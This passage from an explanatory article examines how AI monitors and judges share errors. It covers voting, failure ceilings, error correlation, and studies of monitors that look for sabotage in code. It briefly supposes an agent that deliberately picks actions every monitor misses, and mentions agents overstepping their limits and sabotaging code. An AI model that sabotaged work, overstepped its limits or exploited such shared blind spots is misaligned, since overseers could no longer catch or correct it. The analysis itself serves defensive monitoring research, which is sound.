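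A monitor's similarity to the agent it checks also matters. In another part of the study, nine language models judged free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). A monitor could likewise approve an agent's action because it shares the agent's misconception.

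### Does a vote beat the best single model?

Voting can still be useful when errors are correlated. Kohli tested nine judges, equivalent to about two effective votes, on four tasks. Three tasks ask how two or more short texts relate to each other, and the fourth asks which of two chatbot answers is better. Kohli compared the judges' majority vote with the best single judge and with a simulation in which the judges erred independently but each kept its own pattern of errors on easy, medium and hard items.

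| Task | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (chatbot answers) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence. A company that treated a unanimous verdict as near-certain would be badly overconfident.

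More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped only a little. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and using a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. At best, these closed 11% of the gap between the majority vote's actual accuracy and the accuracy it would have if the judges' errors were independent. A third method, which gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation between their errors on MNLI from 0.39 to 0.46.

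Using judges from different companies did not help much either. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies, which included the three most correlated pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was about average, but removing it raised the majority's accuracy by 1.3 points because its errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o.

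For the first three tasks, the "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people. Some apparent errors may therefore be defensible readings of an ambiguous text, but the judges were worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also estimates that groups of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the models. That comparison favours people, because any mistake that most people share is counted as correct.

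*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with legal questions. The study tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. The majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

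Still, the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average model scored only 74.6%. The majority vote on MNLI in Kohli's study also beat the average judge, by 4.5 points. Comparing a vote with the best model is unfair if nobody knows in advance which model is best, and finding out takes labelled cases. So a vote can be a sensible choice for a company that has several monitors and no good record of their performance.

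Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the models collectively "know" the answers but voting fails to extract them. The figure doesn't support this conclusion, because if 15 models had each picked one of the four options at random, at least one would have been right on 98.7% of the questions.

### When every model fails

A rule that picks one of the models' answers cannot be right when all of them are wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses this to derive an upper limit on the accuracy of voting, cascades and programs that choose a model for each question. If all the models fail on a share β of the questions, the accuracy of these methods cannot exceed 1 − β.

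| Task | Models | Questions | Best single model | At least one model right | All models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| Programming contests | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| Science, multiple choice (GPQA) | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 100% | 0% |

There were only 17 failures in mathematics and 5 in programming, so the true rates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for mathematics is 3.0% to 8.1%.

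The multiple-choice format seems to explain why the models never all failed on the same science question. With only four options and dozens of models, at least one model will usually be right by luck. Chen put 79 of the science questions to models again without the answer options, and a panel of language models graded the replies. This time, all the models failed on 10 of the 79 questions (12.7%).

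Most yes-or-no monitors raise no alarm by default, so they rarely catch a danger by luck, even though they have only two possible answers. Suppose three monitors each raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless actions, independently. If none of them can tell a dangerous action from a harmless one, the chance that at least one raises an alarm is about 14%. The free-text result is therefore the better guide for dangers that monitors cannot recognise.

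The correlations between pairs of monitors cannot reveal how often all of them fail. Suppose three monitors each miss half of all dangerous actions, and every pair has uncorrelated misses. These facts are compatible with all three of the following patterns:

| Pattern of misses | All three miss |
|---|---|
| All three err independently | 12.5% |
| Either none misses or exactly two do, with all four combinations equally likely | 0% |
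| Either exactly one misses or all three do, with all four combinations equally likely | 25% |

A company that measured only pairs of monitors would get the same numbers in each case. In Chen's mathematics data, a standard statistical model that reproduced the correlations between pairs predicted that all 67 AI models would fail together on 2.3% of the questions, less than half the observed 5.2%. Chen attributes the gap to a few questions that every model gets wrong. Those questions have the same effect as the shared log in the earlier calculation of miss rates.

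The ceiling does not apply to conclusions drawn from reports about different facts, such as the leak that the reports from monitors A and B together imply. But this kind of pooling fails if either report is wrong, so the company needs to know how often each monitor errs on its own question.

Even gains below the ceiling can be hard to achieve. Chen trained several programs to choose the best of 15 models for each question, and none recovered more than about 9% of the possible gain. A language model given descriptions of the 15 chose the best overall model every time. Blocking an action whenever any monitor raises an alarm does catch as many dangerous actions as the ceiling allows, but the company then also gets every monitor's false alarms.

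### Better monitors or more independent ones?

Two monitors can miss the same action because both miss many actions, or because their misses coincide more than chance would predict. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two causes. If monitors miss dangerous actions at rates p₁ and p₂, and φ is the correlation between their misses, then

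P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The table applies the formula to invented pairs in which both monitors have the same miss rate.

| Pair of monitors | Each misses | Correlation φ | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| More independent | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
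| More accurate | 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |
| Much more accurate, but more alike | 5% | 0.50 | 2.6% |

The last row is relevant to the trend Goel and colleagues found. As models become more capable, their errors may grow more alike even as the number of errors they share falls. Because of this similarity, a second monitor adds less protection than one with independent errors would.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models from five families, each judging whether the same claims were true. They counted how often two models accepted the same false claim, which corresponds to two monitors missing the same danger. They read the models' verdicts from their text output and from two types of activation probe. With one type of probe, choosing models from different families cut the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, and shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With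 the other, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Shared errors varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so a company would learn much more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

Switching from text output to probes helped more, cutting shared errors from 13.3% to 9.1% with the first type of probe. Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the thresholds so that both methods accepted the same share of claims. Almost all of the improvement came from accuracy, as the overlap expected by chance fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation hardly changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%. Reading activations instead of text therefore did not make two models' errors more independent. The comparison is somewhat uneven because only the probes were trained on labelled claims.

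The study also offers a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. It pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Exactly one of the two is true, so if two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. A company could ask two monitors, in separate questions, whether someone had authorised a transfer and whether nobody had. The monitors share an error at least as often as they both accept both statements.

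The minimum can be far below the actual number of shared errors. After Gorbett and colleagues removed the models' bias towards answering "yes", the minimum accounted for 30% to 78% of the shared errors in text output, depending on the dataset, and 5% to 77% with probes. In the remaining errors, both models consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Nobody can distinguish these errors from correct answers by looking at the verdicts alone. Two monitors that never contradict themselves in the same place may therefore be accurate, or they may consistently make the same mistakes.

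The test closest to real monitoring is in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026). Jha ran 24 small and medium-sized models as monitors that looked for deliberate sabotage in code. The models came from nine lineages, each with separate initial training. On sabotaged code, more skilled monitors agreed more with the others (rank correlation 0.84).

This agreement is partly a good sign, because two strong monitors may give similar scores when both have detected the sabotage. Weak monitors may disagree because each is wrong on different cases, so a team that chooses monitors for low agreement may end up with bad ones. In Jha's data, the overall agreement between two monitors was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how much their combination improved on the better of the two.

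Mixing lineages did not improve detection when the monitors were equally skilled, and the gain from combining monitors shrank as their skill rose. Methods that chose monitors by their correlations did no better on new cases than picking the best single monitor. Jha also reports that such findings can be fragile. With 22 monitors, those from the same lineage agreed significantly more than those from different ones, but the difference was no longer significant after two more monitors were added. All the monitors were far smaller than the leading models, and each judged a short program rather than a long session, which would contain more separate pieces of evidence.

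### Where combining monitors has helped

Jha describes an earlier experiment by Koran and colleagues that is more favourable to pooling. They built 12 code monitors from one small model, GPT-4.1-mini, by varying its instructions and further training. Of the varied groups of five, 94.6% did better than one call to the larger GPT-4.1, at about the same cost. The best varied group of three also gained 2.4 times as much as three copies of the same monitor. So even monitors that share a base model can differ in useful ways. But the groups of five did not consistently beat GPT-5.1, a much stronger single monitor.

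Combining models seems to work best when they are about equally good. Chen found that three different models of similar accuracy were on average 2.7 points more accurate together than three answers from the best of them. When Chen formed every possible group of three from 15 models of unequal quality, the majority vote on a hard benchmark was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member, because the weaker models outvoted the strong one.

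Apollo Research provides the best evidence for combining judges from different companies, and its task is close to real monitoring because the models read whole coding sessions. Its best combinations of two and three judges all mixed companies. To see why, Apollo Research compared the judges' deviations from the reference severity scores. These deviations correlated at up to 0.78 between Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while the Gemini models had no comparable family pattern. Claude models often identified a violation but discounted it if the work was internal or still being planned, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 discounted violations least. Averaging scores from the Claude and GPT families partly cancels these tendencies.

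The pattern may explain why mixing models from different companies helped here but barely mattered in the studies by Jha and by Gorbett and colleagues. A model's severity score for a known violation may depend on choices its company makes in training, while its ability to notice a violation may depend more on how hard the evidence is to interpret, which is the same for every model. If so, mixing model families should improve severity scores more than the detection of hidden dangers. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the correlations also depend on Apollo Research's reference scores, which came from language models. An error in a reference score would make all the judges seem to deviate together, while an error that the judges share with the reference would not show up.

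Pooling can also save money. Apollo Research found that averaging two cheap models often beat a single run of an expensive one. The cheap pair it recommends, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano, cost about 4 cents per session, compared with 42 cents for Claude Opus 4.8, the best single judge.

Monitors can also fail together because they share inputs, and giving them different inputs addresses this. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that, at equal safety, a rule that counted distinct sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%. Combining different kinds of monitor can help too, as the cascades of probes and language models showed. This is compatible with Gorbett and colleagues' finding that probes are no more independent than text output, because they compared probes with other probes and did not combine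 a probe with a text-based monitor.

### How far exams resemble monitoring

Most of these measurements come from exam questions or from judging short texts. Every model in an exam receives the same question, so the results reveal weaknesses the models share but are weak evidence about monitors that read separate records. Monitors A and B might run on the same model and still fail on different cases, because one reads the network log and the other reads the permission table. In this respect, exam results probably overstate how often a well-designed set of monitors would fail together.

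Some of the hardest Colombian questions are more like monitoring tasks. Two of the ten hardest concerned a government resolution that the models had not been given. No model answered the first correctly, and only one answered the second correctly. Another question depended on a court ruling that was probably too recent to be in the models' training data. Several monitors could fail in the same way if the log they all read lacked the important entry, and a more capable model would not necessarily do better.

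In other respects, exams may understate the problem. Exam questions do not adapt to the models that answer them, but an agent that wanted to avoid detection could look for actions that all its monitors miss. Even if such actions are rare in ordinary sessions, the agent could choose them every time. A rate of shared failure measured on ordinary work would be a poor guide to the risk from that agent.

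Exam scores also mix different kinds of error, but misses and false alarms need separate estimates. Gorbett and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring shared errors only on false claims, and Jha measures agreement only on sabotaged code. Kohli's main figure combines all types of item, but within any single type the judges together were worth no more than 2.4 independent votes.

These studies show no sign that errors become independent as models improve. The percentages of shared errors are out of date, because newer models make fewer errors on these tests. But Chen's study, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found questions that every model failed, and Apollo Research found that stronger judges agreed more with one another.

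A company can get a more relevant figure by running all its monitors on the same labelled examples of dangerous actions and counting how often they all miss the same one. This takes more examples than teams usually have. If none of 300 representative examples gets past every monitor, the company can be 95% confident that the monitors all miss less than about 1% of such actions. Anthropic's test of its own monitor included 52 real overstepping actions. With that many examples, the same result would only show that the rate is below about 6%.
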